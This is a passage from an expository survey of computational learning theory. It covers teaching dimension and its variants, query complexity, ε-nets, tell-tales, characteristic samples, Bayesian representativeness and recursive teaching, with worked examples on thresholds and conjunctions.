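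Lee and colleagues prove that the *average* for monotone formulas is at most s(n + 5), which is 615 here, provided s is below a limit that grows exponentially with n. There are 2^n monotone terms, and most ways of choosing s of them give a formula in which no term makes another redundant. Rules with exactly s terms therefore outnumber rules with fewer terms by a factor of at least 2^n/(4s). Even if every rule with fewer terms needed all 2^n instances, these rules would add at most 4s to the average, and (n + 1)s + 4s = s(n + 5).

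When formulas may also require features to be absent, the same rule can have several shortest formulas, and it is harder to tell which rules are easy to teach. The teacher's examples are still similar to the earlier ones. For a typical term, Lee and colleagues use two positive instances with opposite values on every feature the term ignores, like 01001 and 01111 for the running conjunction. They add the negative instances that differ from either one in a single feature. All but a fraction of about s/2^n of the rules are easy to teach this way, and the average number of examples again grows only in proportion to ns, even though the teaching dimension is exponential in n.

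They find a milder version of the same pattern for rules that depend on at most k of the n features. If the target depends on exactly k, the teacher shows all 2^k combinations of those features and leaves the other features absent. The learner knows that at most k features matter, so it can rule out the rest. To teach the always-negative rule, however, the teacher must show every combination of values for every set of k features, which takes at least on the order of 2^k log n examples. Most rules in the class depend on exactly k features, so the average number of examples needed is barely above 2^k, however large n is.

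*Average-case Complexity of Teaching Convex Polytopes via Halfspace Queries*, by Kumar, Singla and colleagues (2020), gives a geometric example in which n flat boundaries divide a d-dimensional space into regions. The teacher identifies one region by saying which side of chosen boundaries it lies on. The number of examples needed is proportional to n for the worst region, but only to d on average across regions.

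A hundred lines in the plane, no two parallel and no three meeting in a point, form 5,051 regions. To identify a region, the teacher has to name exactly the lines that form its sides, since crossing a side changes the answer for that line alone. A region in the middle may have a hundred sides, but the average is 3.96, because the lines cut one another into 10,000 pieces and each piece is a side of two regions.

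| Class | Hardest rule | Average |
|---|---|---|
| thresholds, 1 to 100 | 2 | 1.98 |
| "all positive" and its rivals, 1 to 100 | 100 | 1.98 |
| conjunctions of 5 features | 6 | 5.2 |
| the same with the always-negative rule | 32 | 5.3 |
| points and lines, p = 31 | 33 | 17.5 |
| monotone DNF, 200 features, up to 3 terms | at least 10,000 | at most 615 |
| regions between 100 lines | up to 100 | 3.96 |

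The average also has a weakness, because it counts every rule equally. Among the DNF formulas, the long ones that use all the terms allowed need few examples, and there are so many of them that they keep the average low. Nobody would ever write most of them down. The shorter formulas need more examples, and a real teacher is arguably more likely to have one of those in mind.

### A learner who asks for labels

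In a *membership query*, the learner picks an instance and asks for its label. Once the learner has asked enough queries to be certain of the target rule, the instances and their labels form a teaching set. Goldman and Kearns observe that a learner therefore cannot guarantee to identify every rule with fewer queries than the teaching dimension.

A learner that chooses its own queries often needs more examples than a teacher would give. Each answer is yes or no, so q queries can distinguish at most 2^q rules. Identifying one of the 101 thresholds therefore takes at least seven queries in the worst case. Binary search achieves this minimum, but a teacher needs only two examples.

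The gap is bigger for conjunctions. A learner who already has one positive instance needs only five queries, each changing one feature of that instance. If the label turns negative, the rule requires that feature's original value. But finding a positive instance can take many queries, because a rule that requires a particular value for all five features has only one positive instance among the 32. If the first 30 answers are all negative, two such rules are still possible, so the learner needs 31 queries in the worst case. A teacher needs only 6 examples, because the teacher can start with a positive one.

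The gap is even wider when the possible rules are "all but 1" through "all but 100", without "all positive". One example teaches any of these rules, but a learner may have to ask about 99 numbers to find the exception.

### The extended teaching dimension

The teaching dimension doesn't capture this difficulty because it covers only labellings that belong to some rule in the class. Until the learner finds the exception, every answer is "positive", just as it would be under the "all positive" labelling, which is not in the class. *Generalized Teaching Dimensions and the Query Complexity of Learning* (Hegedüs, 1995) therefore extends the definition to every possible labelling of the instances.

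*Classifying the Arithmetical Complexity of Teaching Models* (Beros, Gao and Zilles, 2016) states the definition of the *extended teaching dimension* (XTD) in terms of specifying sets. A *specifying set* for a labelling is a set of instances on which at most one rule in the class agrees with that labelling. The XTD is the smallest d for which every labelling has a specifying set of at most d instances. For a labelling that is itself a rule in the class, a specifying set is a teaching set without the labels, so the XTD is never smaller than the teaching dimension.

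For thresholds, the teaching dimension and the extended teaching dimension (XTD) are equal. If a labelling makes 1 positive, that example alone leaves only the rule "at least 1". If it makes 100 negative, that example alone leaves only "at least 101". Otherwise, a negative number comes directly before a positive one between 1 and 100, and those two examples leave a single threshold, whatever the other labels are. For conjunctions without the always-negative rule, the XTD is 31, because the all-negative labelling still fits two rules after any thirty instances.

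The XTD limits the number of queries from both sides:

XTD(C) ≤ queries needed in the worst case ≤ XTD(C) · log₂ |C|

The lower bound follows from answering every query according to a labelling that has no specifying set smaller than the XTD. If the learner has asked fewer than XTD questions, at least two rules still fit all the answers.

The upper bound comes from a learner that works in rounds. In each round, it gives every instance the label that most of the surviving rules give it, then asks about the instances in a specifying set for this majority labelling. If all the answers agree with the labelling, at most one rule survives and the search is over. If an answer disagrees, it eliminates at least half of the surviving rules, so there are at most log₂ |C| rounds. The argument needs the extended definition because the majority labelling is often not a rule in the class.

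| Class | TD | XTD | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| thresholds, 1 to 100 | 2 | 2 | 7 |
| "all but 1" to "all but 100" | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| the same with "all positive" | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| conjunctions of 5 features | 6 | 31 | 31 |
| the same with the always-negative rule | 32 | 32 | 32 |

Adding one rule to a class can greatly change its teaching dimension but hardly changes the number of queries. *A New Abstract Combinatorial Dimension* attributes to Hellerstein and colleagues the result that the ordinary teaching dimension determines which *projection-closed* classes a learner can learn efficiently from membership queries. A class is projection-closed if fixing the value of a feature always turns a rule in the class into another rule in the class. The class of conjunctions is projection-closed only if it includes the always-negative rule, because fixing v1 as absent makes the conjunction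 "v1" negative everywhere. With that rule included, the teaching dimension of the class is 32, which matches the number of queries.

Researchers have defined further measures for other kinds of queries. *Queries Revisited* (Angluin, 2001) reviews eight "dimensions" that researchers have used to count queries, including the teaching dimension and the VC dimension.

#### When a small error is allowed

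In *active learning*, the learner chooses which instances to have labelled from a large unlabelled pool, and only has to reach an error of at most ε. *Teaching Dimension and the Complexity of Active Learning* (Hanneke, 2007) adapts the XTD to this setting by measuring it on a random sample of instances instead of all of them. The resulting quantity gives an upper bound on the number of labels the learner has to request.

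A later paper by Hanneke and Yang (2014), *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning*, replaces the XTD-based quantity with a simpler one, the *star number*. This is the size of the largest set of instances for which the class contains a central rule and, for each instance in the set, another rule that disagrees with the central one on that instance and no other in the set. Hanneke and Yang prove that the XTD-based quantity, maximized over all samples, equals the star number. So do almost all the other measures previously proposed for active learning.

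Thresholds have star number 2, even on a continuous line, so a learner can closely approximate one with about log(1/ε) labels. For intervals on a line, the star number is infinite. However many instances are chosen, the central rule can be an interval far from all of them, and replacing it with a tiny interval around one of them changes only that instance's label. A teacher can still describe an interval on a grid with four examples, but an active learner first has to find it. If the interval covers only slightly more than a fraction ε of the instances, the search can take on the order of 1/ε labels, hardly fewer than with random examples.

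These differences between classes matter most when the labels are reliable. Hanneke and Yang find that the number of labels needed depends on the star number when there is little noise. In a standard model of noisy labels, once the noise is high enough, all classes with the same VC dimension need roughly the same number of labels.

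## What makes a sample representative

A pollster wants a small sample that resembles the whole population, while a teacher wants one that leaves no doubt about the rule. Most people would call either sample "representative", but researchers have given the word several exact definitions, and a sample that meets one can fail another badly.

The threshold class shows this. The target is again "at least 60", and all hundred numbers are equally likely. The teacher's pair, 59 labelled negative and 60 labelled positive, rules out every rule except the target. The evenly spaced list 5, 15, 25, …, 95, with correct labels, leaves ten rules, "at least 56" to "at least 65". But the list is better for estimating how often each of the 101 rules is wrong.

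### Estimating every rule's error

A rule's *sample error* is the fraction of the examples that it mislabels. *Understanding Machine Learning* calls a sample *ε-representative* if, for every rule h in the class,

|sample error of h − true error of h| ≤ ε

The rule "at least 59" mislabels one number in a hundred, so its true error is 0.01. It also mislabels one of the teacher's two examples, so its sample error is 0.5, which is 0.49 too high. Every wrong threshold mislabels exactly one of the two examples, so a learner can use them to tell whether a threshold is right but not how wrong it is. For example, "at least 1" also has a sample error of 0.5, although it mislabels 59 numbers.

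The evenly spaced list does this much better. The rule "at least 40" mislabels 45 and 55, two of the ten examples, so its error on the list is 0.2, the same as its true error. For any threshold, the two errors differ by at most 0.05. The rule "at least 65", for example, has this largest difference because it fits all ten examples but mislabels the five numbers from 60 to 64.

The list would work nearly as well for other targets, whereas the teacher's pair is useful for only one. With the list, the discrepancy rises to 0.09 in the worst case. For example, if the target were "at least 56", the rule "at least 65" would still fit every example but mislabel nine numbers.

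Har-Peled's *On Complexity, Sampling, and ε-Nets and ε-Samples* (2022) explains representative samples using an opinion poll. The population is a country's citizens, and each question defines the set of people who would answer yes. An *ε-sample* is a group of citizens in which, for every question, the share who would answer yes is within ε of the share in the whole population.

A small sample can be representative only for a limited class of rules. No group smaller than the whole country can match the national share of every possible set of citizens, because the set of all people outside the group has a share of zero within it. The class of all labellings of the 32 five-feature instances has the same problem. For any five different examples, one labelling is right on those five and wrong on the other 27, so its sample error is 0 and its true error is 0.84.

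*Understanding Machine Learning* proves that if a learner picks the rule with the lowest error on an ε/2-representative sample, that rule's true error is within ε of that of the best rule in the class, the one with the lowest true error. The chosen rule's true error is at most ε/2 above its sample error. Its sample error is no higher than the best rule's sample error, which is at most ε/2 above the best rule's true error. The proof holds even if no rule in the class is perfect.

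For random draws, the book gives a sufficient sample size for a finite class H:

m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ) / (2ε²)

The derivation starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that an average of independent draws is far from its expected value. For a single rule and a sample of m examples, the probability that the sample error differs from the true error by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2mε²). The remaining steps are the same as for the PAC formula.

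With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the thresholds need 416 random examples. With ε = 0.05 they need 1,661, whereas ten evenly spaced examples achieve the same accuracy for this target. So choosing examples deliberately helps with estimation as well as with teaching. Spacing them evenly requires knowing how the instances are distributed but, unlike teaching, doesn't require knowing the target.

### Exposing every bad rule

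A learner who just wants to avoid bad rules needs only an *ε-net*. This is a sample that contains, for every rule with true error at least ε, at least one example that the rule mislabels. A consistent learner therefore cannot choose any of those rules.

Each rival has a *disagreement set*, the instances that it and the target label differently. If the target is "at least 60", the disagreement set of "at least 50" is the numbers from 50 to 59. An ε-net contains at least one instance from every disagreement set whose probability is at least ε. The numbers 55 and 64 form a 0.05-net for this target. Only the thresholds from 56 to 64 are consistent with both labels, and each of them is wrong on at most four numbers.

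Every rule with a true error above ε misclassifies at least one example in an ε-representative sample, because its sample error is within ε of its true error and so cannot be zero. The converse is false: a sample on which all of these rules make a mistake need not be ε-representative. For example, every wrong threshold misclassifies an example in the teacher's pair, but for some of these thresholds the sample error differs from the true error by almost 1/2.

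A teaching set must hit every disagreement set, however small, so it acts as an ε-net with ε at zero. In a finite class where every instance has positive probability, ε only has to be as small as the smallest error of any other rule in the class. For the thresholds this is 0.01, so a 0.01-net for "at least 60" is the same thing as a teaching set for it. For the running example, the conjunction "not v1, and v2, and v5", the closest other rules differ from it on 2 of the 32 instances, so a 0.0625-net is enough.

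ε-nets and teaching sets can differ if some instances never occur. Suppose the distribution never produces the number 59. An ε-net can then leave out 59, because a learner that wrongly chose "at least 59" would never misclassify an instance it met. A teaching set still has to include 59, because teaching sets depend only on the class and the target, not on how often the learner will meet each instance.

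The PAC formula for finite classes concerns ε-nets, because it bounds the probability that some bad rule fits every example. For the thresholds with ε = 0.1, it gives 77 random examples, compared with 416 for an ε-representative sample. The gap grows as ε shrinks, because the PAC formula divides by ε and the other formula divides by ε². At ε = 0.05, the figures are 153 and 1,661.

#### Why the number of rules can drop out

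For classes with finite VC dimension d, there are sample sizes for ε-nets that do not depend on the number of rules. *Understanding Machine Learning* proves that

m ≥ (8/ε) · (2d ln(16e/ε) + ln(2/δ))

random examples are enough, provided δ is below 1/4. Har-Peled gives a version with better constants, the larger of (4/ε) log₂(4/δ) and (8d/ε) log₂(16/ε), and credits the underlying theorem to Haussler and Welzl. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, these come to 1,268 and 586 examples for the thresholds. Both are far above 77, so they are useful only for much larger or infinite classes.

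The proof in *Understanding Machine Learning* uses a second random sample of the same size, m. If the first sample contains none of the mistakes of some rule with a true error of at least ε, then with probability at least one half the second contains at least εm/2 of that rule's mistakes. The probability that the first sample fails in this way is therefore at most twice the probability that, for some rule, the first sample contains no mistakes and the second contains at least εm/2.

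Because the draws are independent, we can treat the 2m examples as if they had been split into two halves at random. The probability that a particular rule's mistakes all land in the second half is at most e^(−εm/4). Only the rules' labels on these 2m examples matter, and thresholds can label 2m different numbers in only 2m + 1 ways, however many thresholds there are. The probability that this happens for any of those labellings is therefore at most (2m + 1)e^(−εm/4), which approaches zero as m grows.

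Har-Peled applies the theorem to an unknown disk in the plane. The learner labels random points and then picks any disk that contains all the positive points and none of the negative ones. The chosen disk's mistakes lie in the region that belongs to exactly one of the two disks. If that region had probability above ε, a sample that is an ε-net would contain a point in it, and the chosen disk would have mislabelled that point.

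### Samples that settle a learner for good

So far, the learner has received the whole sample before deciding. In another line of research, which grew out of the study of grammar, examples keep arriving forever. In 1967, E. Mark Gold asked what it would mean for a learner to identify a language, which he treated as a set of strings. In *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007) explain that Gold considered both learning from positive and negative examples and learning from positive examples alone.

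When a learner sees only positive examples, the strings of the language arrive one at a time, in any order, and every string turns up eventually. After each string, the learner names a rule. It succeeds if, from some point on, it always names the same correct rule. It does not have to know when it has reached that point.

The danger in this setting is a guess that is too broad. If the target is "at least 60", a learner that guesses "at least 70" will eventually see a positive example, such as 65, that contradicts its guess. But no positive example can contradict the guess "at least 50".

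#### Tell-tales

Dana Angluin, a computer scientist, found the condition that removes this danger. Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026), in *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, state it in terms of *tell-tale* sets. A tell-tale for a rule L is a finite set of L's positive instances such that no other rule in the class both contains the whole set and fits inside L. (A rule "contains" the instances that it labels positive.)

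The number 60 by itself is a tell-tale for "at least 60", because every threshold rule that fits inside the target starts at 60 or higher, and only the target contains 60. For the running conjunction, the two positive examples 01001 and 01111 together are a tell-tale. Neither is enough alone, because a rule that specifies the values of all five features could contain just that instance.

A tell-tale is much weaker than a teaching set. The positive example 60 leaves every threshold from 1 to 60 possible. Beros and colleagues define a *positive teaching dimension* for teachers who can only give positive examples, and set it to infinity when no teaching set of positive examples exists. It is infinite for "at least 60", because every positive example of that rule also fits "at least 1".

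Tell-tales nevertheless allow a learner to succeed in the end. Suppose the rules form a list. The learner always names the first rule on the list that fits every example so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared. The target's tell-tale is finite, so it will appear at some point. There are then only finitely many earlier rules to worry about:

- If an earlier rule does not contain some instance of the target, it drops out when that instance arrives.
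- If an earlier rule contains the whole target and more, its tell-tale never appears in full. Otherwise the target would be a rule that contains the tell-tale and fits inside the broader rule, which the definition forbids.

As Mansouri and colleagues state Angluin's result, a class whose rules can be listed is learnable from positive examples in Gold's sense exactly when every rule in it has a tell-tale. This version leaves aside whether a computer could carry out the procedure.

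Some very simple classes fail this test. Beros and colleagues cite Gold's example of a class made up of an infinite set and all its finite subsets. Any finite sample from the infinite set is itself a rule in the class and a proper subset of the infinite set, so the infinite set has no tell-tale. A learner who has seen only finitely many strings can therefore never safely conclude that the rule is the infinite set.

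Tell-tales can also exist where finite teaching sets do not. The thresholds on the natural numbers, together with the rule that labels every number negative, have an infinite teaching dimension. But each threshold has a tell-tale of one number, and the always-negative rule has an empty one, because it labels no number positive and no other rule can label fewer.

Mansouri and colleagues consider a learner that only has to produce new positive instances, without naming the rule. They call its output *certifiable* if it is correct under every rule that fits the examples so far. For example, if the rule is a threshold on the natural numbers, a learner that has seen that 75 is positive can produce 76, 77 and so on with certainty. It cannot be certain of the threshold itself from any number of positive examples, unless they include the smallest natural number.

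#### Characteristic samples

Researchers in grammar learning usually call a representative sample with both positive and negative examples a *characteristic sample*. Angluin and Fisman (2024), in *Constructing Concise Characteristic Samples for Acceptors of Omega Regular Languages*, define it for a particular language and a particular learning algorithm. The algorithm must return the right answer from this sample and from any larger, correctly labelled sample that includes it.

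Suppose an algorithm sets the threshold halfway between the largest negative and the smallest positive example, rounding up. From 50, negative, and 70, positive, it gets the correct threshold, 60. But if someone adds the correct example 65, positive, the threshold moves to 58, so 50 and 70 are not a characteristic sample. 59, negative, and 61, positive, form a characteristic sample because they give 60 and no further correct example changes that. Only 60 itself could shift the midpoint, to 59.5, which rounds up to 60.

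The examples 59 and 61 fit two thresholds, and a consistent learner could choose either, so a characteristic sample for a particular algorithm need not be a teaching set. However, every teaching set is a characteristic sample for every consistent algorithm, because adding correct examples cannot make a ruled-out rule fit the data again.

Gold also proposed that every grammar should have a characteristic sample whose size is polynomial in the size of the grammar. The size of a sample is the total length of its strings, because a few enormous strings are no easier to learn from than many short ones. De la Higuera's *Characteristic Sets for Polynomial Grammatical Inference* shows that this requirement matches Goldman and Mathias's notion of teachability, and uses the connection to prove that several families of grammars fail it, including the context-free grammars, which describe nested structures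 such as matching brackets.

### Favouring one rule over its rivals

Outside computer science, "representative" often means "typical", as in a typical bird or a typical run of coin tosses. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001), in *The Rational Basis of Representativeness*, define this sense by asking how strongly some data d favour a hypothesis h over its rivals:

R(d, h) = log [ P(d | h) / P(d | not h) ]

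The numerator is the probability of the data if h is true. The denominator is the average probability of the data under the rivals, weighted by how plausible each rival was beforehand:

P(d | not h) = sum over rivals h′ of P(d | h′) · P(h′ | not h)

By Bayes' rule, the log odds of h after seeing the data equal its prior log odds plus R. R therefore measures how far the data shift belief towards h.

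Tenenbaum and Griffiths illustrate this with five tosses of a coin. A fair coin produces five heads in a row as often as any particular mixed sequence, with probability 1/32. But if the coin might also be two-headed, or weighted to land heads 60% of the time, and each of these alternatives has a prior probability of 0.05, then five heads are poor evidence of a fair coin (R = −2.85), while a sequence with three heads and two tails is mildly good evidence (R = 0.59). The scores differ because the alternatives, taken together, make five heads much more likely than the mixed sequence.

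The measure also applies to sets of examples. When the rival hypotheses are all possible normal distributions, the most representative sample is one with the same mean and variance as the population, which agrees with the pollster's sense of "representative". Tenenbaum and Griffiths asked 135 students how well three sets of birds represented birds in general. A robin, an eagle and a seagull scored 6.3 out of 10, while three robins scored only 5.1, although other students had rated the robin as the most representative individual bird.

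In a closer test of the formula, 278 students rated four sequences of coin tosses as examples of four different processes. The Bayesian measure had a correlation of 0.94 with their ratings, compared with 0.92 for a model based on similarity and 0.87 for one based only on the probability of the data under h. For judgements about mammals, the best similarity model had a correlation of 0.88 and the Bayesian measure 0.80, but the difference was not significant. These results are stronger evidence against probability alone, which correlated negatively with the mammal judgements, than for the Bayesian measure over similarity. *Testing a Bayesian Measure of Representativeness Using a Large Image Database* (Abbott, Heller and colleagues, 2011) later extended the measure to how well a single item represents a set.

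#### Labels on instances chosen without regard to the rule

To apply the formula to thresholds, the learner must assume how the examples were chosen. Suppose someone picks numbers without regard to the rule and then labels them. The sample then has the same probability under every rule consistent with it, and probability zero under any other rule. If all rules were equally plausible beforehand, R depends only on the fraction of rival rules that are consistent with the sample.

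The evenly spaced list leaves 9 of the 100 rivals, so R = ln(100/9), or about 2.4. The teacher's pair leaves none, so the denominator is zero and R is infinite. In this sense, a teaching set is as representative as a sample can be. Changing the rivals' prior weights would alter the list's score but not the pair's, as long as every rival had some weight.

#### The size principle

If the examples are instead drawn at random from the target's *positive* instances, a rule with |h| positive instances gives each of them a probability of 1/|h|. The probability of n examples is then 1/|h|ⁿ under every rule that contains them all. Among these rules, each additional example favours the smaller ones more strongly, which is called the *size principle*.

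"At least 60" has 41 positive numbers and "at least 1" has 100. Each positive example therefore favours "at least 60" by a factor of 100/41, about 2.4, and five examples favour it by a factor of 86. If the target were "at least 1", five draws of 60 or higher would be a strange coincidence. But the principle is weak at separating similar rules. "At least 59" has 42 positive numbers, so it takes 29 positive examples just to double the odds against it, while the single negative example 59 eliminates it.

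For the running conjunction, the principle makes positive examples more useful than they are to an arbitrary consistent learner. The table compares three pairs of draws from the target's four positive instances, with all 243 conjunctions equally plausible at the start:

| Two positive examples | Conjunctions left | Probability of the target | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01001 and 01001 again | 32 | 2.0% | 1.6 |
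| 01001 and 01011 | 16 | 10.2% | 3.3 |
| 01001 and 01111 | 8 | 51.2% | 5.5 |

The target produces each of these ordered pairs with probability 1/16, but the rival rules explain some pairs better than others. If 01001 comes up twice, the rule that requires exactly these five values explains the pair far better than the target does. The third pair varies both features that the target ignores, much like a sample of a robin, an eagle and a seagull, so the only remaining rivals are broader than the target.

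The size principle then lowers the probability of those broader rules. A learner who made no assumption about the source of the examples would give each of the eight surviving conjunctions a probability of 12.5%. Under the size principle, the target gets 51.2%, because it has 4 positive instances and the other seven have 8, 16 or 32. Three more positive examples would raise this to 91%. The learner needs no negative examples to reach that figure, but it would never be certain, and it relies on the examples being random draws from the positive instances.

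### How often random draws happen to teach

A random sample may also be a teaching set. The chance that two random numbers from 1 to 100 are 59 and 60 is 1 in 5,000. The chance that five random instances form one of the 128 smallest teaching sets for the running conjunction is about 1 in 2,200.

The average waiting times are easier to compare. For the thresholds, the draws have to include both 59 and 60. Adding the separate waits for each number would count some draws twice, because both waits start at the first draw. Instead, it takes 100/2 = 50 draws on average for either number to appear, and another 100 for the remaining one, for a total of 150.

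A formula that also works for harder cases gives the same answer. To find the average wait until several events have all happened, add the average waits for each event, subtract the average wait for whichever comes first in each pair, add the average wait for whichever comes first in each group of three, and so on. For 59 and 60, this is 100 + 100 − 50 = 150.

The draws teach the running conjunction once they have hit seven disagreement sets:

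| What the examples must show | Instances that show it |
|---|---|
| v3 can be absent | 01001, 01011 |
| v3 can be present | 01101, 01111 |
| v4 can be absent | 01001, 01101 |
| v4 can be present | 01011, 01111 |
| "not v1" is required | four negative instances that break only this requirement |
| "v2" is required | four negative instances that break only this requirement |
| "v5" is required | four negative instances that break only this requirement |

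A set of j instances takes 32/j draws on average to produce its first hit. Adding and subtracting over all combinations of the seven sets, and collecting the terms in which the combined sets have the same number of instances, gives

32 × (4/2 − 4/3 + 4/4 − 12/6 + 12/7 − 6/8 + 12/10 − 12/11 + 4/12 − 4/14 + 4/15 − 1/16) ≈ 31.7

So about 32 random draws do the work of five chosen examples. Because draws repeat, 32 of them show only about 20 different instances.

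The number of random draws needed to identify a rule varies widely within the class. The rule with no requirements takes 4.8 draws on average, compared with two chosen examples. A rule that requires all five features takes nearly 78, compared with six, because the draws usually have to include its one positive instance and five particular negative ones.

These figures are for exact identification, which takes many random examples. A random sample of 77 is enough to keep a threshold learner's error to 10%, but it includes both 59 and 60 only 29% of the time. Getting both with 95% probability takes 366 examples. The finite-class formula with ε = 0.01 gives 762, about twice as many as needed.

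If the number 59 came up only once in a million draws, the average wait would rise to about a million draws, while the teacher would still need two examples. But the learner would lose almost nothing by getting 59 wrong. The instances that random draws leave uncertain tend to be those the learner will rarely meet, as long as future instances come from the same source.

### Which sample suits which purpose

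The following table applies all the definitions to four samples for "at least 60". For R, it assumes that someone chose the instances without regard to the rule and that all thresholds were equally plausible:

| Labelled examples | Largest misjudged error | Worst error of a surviving rule | Rules left | Contains a tell-tale | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 59 and 60 | 0.49 | 0 | 1 | yes | infinite |
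| 55 and 64 | 0.45 | 0.04 | 9 | no | 2.5 |
| 5, 15, …, 95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 10 | no | 2.4 |
| 60 only | 0.99 | 0.59 | 60 | yes | 0.5 |

The teaching set is the best choice for conveying a known rule to a learner who considers the right class of rules, but it is a bad choice for grading the learner afterwards. If an exam consisted of only 59 and 60, every wrong threshold would score 50%, whether it was off by one or by fifty. Grading a learner requires an ε-representative sample, as does choosing between rules that are all somewhat wrong.

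An ε-net is enough when the class contains the target and a small error is acceptable. Its main advantage is that nobody has to design it, since random draws produce one with high probability even if the target and the distribution are unknown. Tell-tales suit a learner that receives only positive examples and can keep revising its guess indefinitely, but they don't help a learner that has to know when to stop.

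The Bayesian measure fits a learner who finds some rules more plausible than others and makes an assumption about how the examples were produced. It can rank samples that leave several rules possible, which counting the rules that still fit does only crudely. But the learner's assumption has to be right. If someone labelled whatever numbers came up, and these happened to be 80, 90 and 95, a learner who assumed they were drawn at random from the numbers the rule labels positive would wrongly favour high thresholds.

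## Learners that expect helpful examples: recursive and preference-based teaching

A learner who assumes that the positive examples 01001 and 01111 were drawn at random gives the target "not v1, and v2, and v5" a probability of 51.2%. A learner who knows that a helpful teacher chose them can work out the target without any negative examples. If the target ignored v2, a helpful teacher would have shown one positive example with v2 and one without it. Both examples have v2, so the target must require it. The same reasoning yields "not v1" and "v5".

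Zilles, Lange and colleagues built a theory on this kind of inference in *Models of Cooperative Teaching and Learning* (2011). They use a similar conjunction with four features and assume, without testing it, that most people would guess the same rule. The teaching dimension does not take such reasoning into account, because the examples must identify the rule even for a learner who ignores why the teacher chose them.

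Their simplest example is the class with the rule "nothing is positive" and, for each instance, a rule that labels only that instance positive. On the numbers 1 to 100, this is the class of "all positive" and its rivals with the labels swapped, so teaching "nothing is positive" takes all 100 examples and teaching any other rule takes one. But a learner that expects helpful examples can conclude that nothing is positive after seeing only that 12 is negative, because if the rule were "only 37 is positive", for instance, the teacher would have shown 37.

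An earlier model by Balbach gets close to this. Its learner discards every rule that has a teaching set smaller than the number of examples received so far. After two negative examples, it discards all the single-number rules, because each can be taught with one example. The rule "nothing is positive" can therefore be taught with two examples instead of a hundred.

### Teaching plans

Doliwa, Fan and colleagues (2014), in *Recursive Teaching Dimension, VC-Dimension and Sample Compression*, define the model of Zilles and colleagues through *teaching plans*. A teaching plan puts all the rules of a class in some order, c1, c2, …, cN, and assigns to each rule ct a set of labelled examples St. These examples must be consistent with ct and inconsistent with every rule that comes *after* ct. They may still fit rules that come before it. The *recursive teaching dimension* (RTD) is the size of the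 largest set in the best plan:

RTD(C) = min over all teaching plans of max over t of |St|

A learner who knows the plan picks the last rule in it that fits the examples.

The teacher can find a best plan by repeatedly teaching and then removing the rules with the smallest teaching sets among those still left. Chen, Cheng and Tang emphasize in *On the Recursive Teaching Dimension of VC Classes* that teacher and learner can each work out this plan from the class alone, without communicating, which also keeps the model within the usual ban on private codes.

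When the class consists of "nothing is positive" and the hundred single-number rules, the first round removes all the single-number rules, each of which needs one example. The only rule left, "nothing is positive", then needs no examples. The recursive teaching dimension (RTD) is therefore 1, while the teaching dimension is 100.

For the thresholds from 1 to 101, the procedure works inwards from both ends. The first round removes "at least 1", taught by the number 1 labelled positive, and "at least 101", taught by 100 labelled negative. This makes "at least 2" and "at least 100" the easiest rules for the second round. Round 42 removes "at least 60", whose only example is 59, labelled negative. That example also fits every higher threshold, but earlier rounds have already removed those. The RTD is 1, compared with a teaching dimension of 2.

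Another plan lists the thresholds from 1 upwards and uses 60, labelled positive, to teach "at least 60". It also needs only one example per rule, but the teacher and learner must use the same plan. A learner who works inwards from both ends and hears that 60 is positive will pick "at least 51", because that rule comes last among those that fit. A teaching set in the original sense cannot mislead a consistent learner in this way.

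### Conjunctions, boxes and formulas with "or"

Among the conjunctions of five features, the easiest rule to teach is the one with no requirements, which needs two positive examples, such as 00000 and 11111. Once it is removed, the rules with one requirement also need only two examples each. Once those are removed, the same is true of the rules with two requirements, and so on. When the teacher reaches "not v1, and v2, and v5", all the rules with fewer than three requirements have been removed, including the seven other rules that fit 01001 and 01111. These two positive examples are therefore enough, and the three negative ones are unnecessary.

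The RTD of this class is 2, while its teaching dimension is 6. The RTD can't be lower, because some rule has to go first, and in the full class every rule needs at least two examples. As Zilles and colleagues point out, two examples are enough however many features there are. Adding the always-negative rule leaves the RTD at 2, because that rule can go last, where it needs no examples.

For conjunctions, this learner behaves just like Natarajan's cautious learner, who picks the most specific consistent rule, but the two differ when the labels change. If every rule is replaced by its opposite, two negative examples identify the target, and the right choice is now the least specific consistent rule. Zilles and colleagues add that if the labels of only some instances were swapped, neither the most nor the least specific rule would be right. None of these changes affects the RTD, since the order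 of the rules depends only on how easy each one is to tell apart from the rest.

*Teaching and compressing for low VC-dimension* (Moran, Shpilka and colleagues, 2015) compares recursive teaching to Occam's razor, because simpler concepts come first. I find the comparison a little misleading. Conjunctions with few requirements come first in the teaching plan, but a learner who has to choose between several that fit the examples picks the one with the most requirements.

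Boxes also have an RTD of 2. The teacher shows two opposite corners as positive, and the learner takes the smallest box that contains both. For the range from 60 to 75, the teacher shows only 60 and 75 and can leave out 59 and 76. In d dimensions, this replaces 2 + 2d examples with two, because the learner no longer needs a negative example outside each side.

The savings are even larger for monotone formulas in disjunctive normal form. With 200 features and at most three terms per formula, the teacher may need 10,000 or more examples to prove that a two-term formula has no third term. The teacher can skip this proof in a plan that lists broader rules before narrower ones. For each term, the teacher shows the positive instance that has only the features in that term. Any monotone rule that labels these instances positive must also label all the target's other positive instances positive,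 so every other rule that fits the examples is broader than the target and comes earlier in the plan.

This takes one example per term. Doliwa and colleagues show that for formulas with up to m terms, the RTD is exactly m if there are at least m² + 1 features, so it is 3 here.

### Starting from the learner's preferences

In a teaching plan, the learner's preferences follow from the order in which the teacher removes the rules. Gao, Ries, Simon and Zilles started from the preferences instead. In their model, *preference-based teaching*, a set of examples teaches the target if the learner prefers the target to every other rule that fits them. Any preferences are allowed as long as they contain no cycles. A class is measured by the number of examples its hardest rule needs under the most favourable preferences. *On a Combinatorial Problem Arising in Machine Teaching* (2024) lists both this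 model and the recursive one.

For a finite class, the recursive and preference-based teaching dimensions are equal. A teaching plan becomes a preference order if the learner prefers later rules to earlier ones. The examples for each rule exclude all later rules, so the learner prefers that rule to any other that fits them. Conversely, listing the rules from least to most preferred gives a teaching plan, because the examples for each rule exclude every rule after it.

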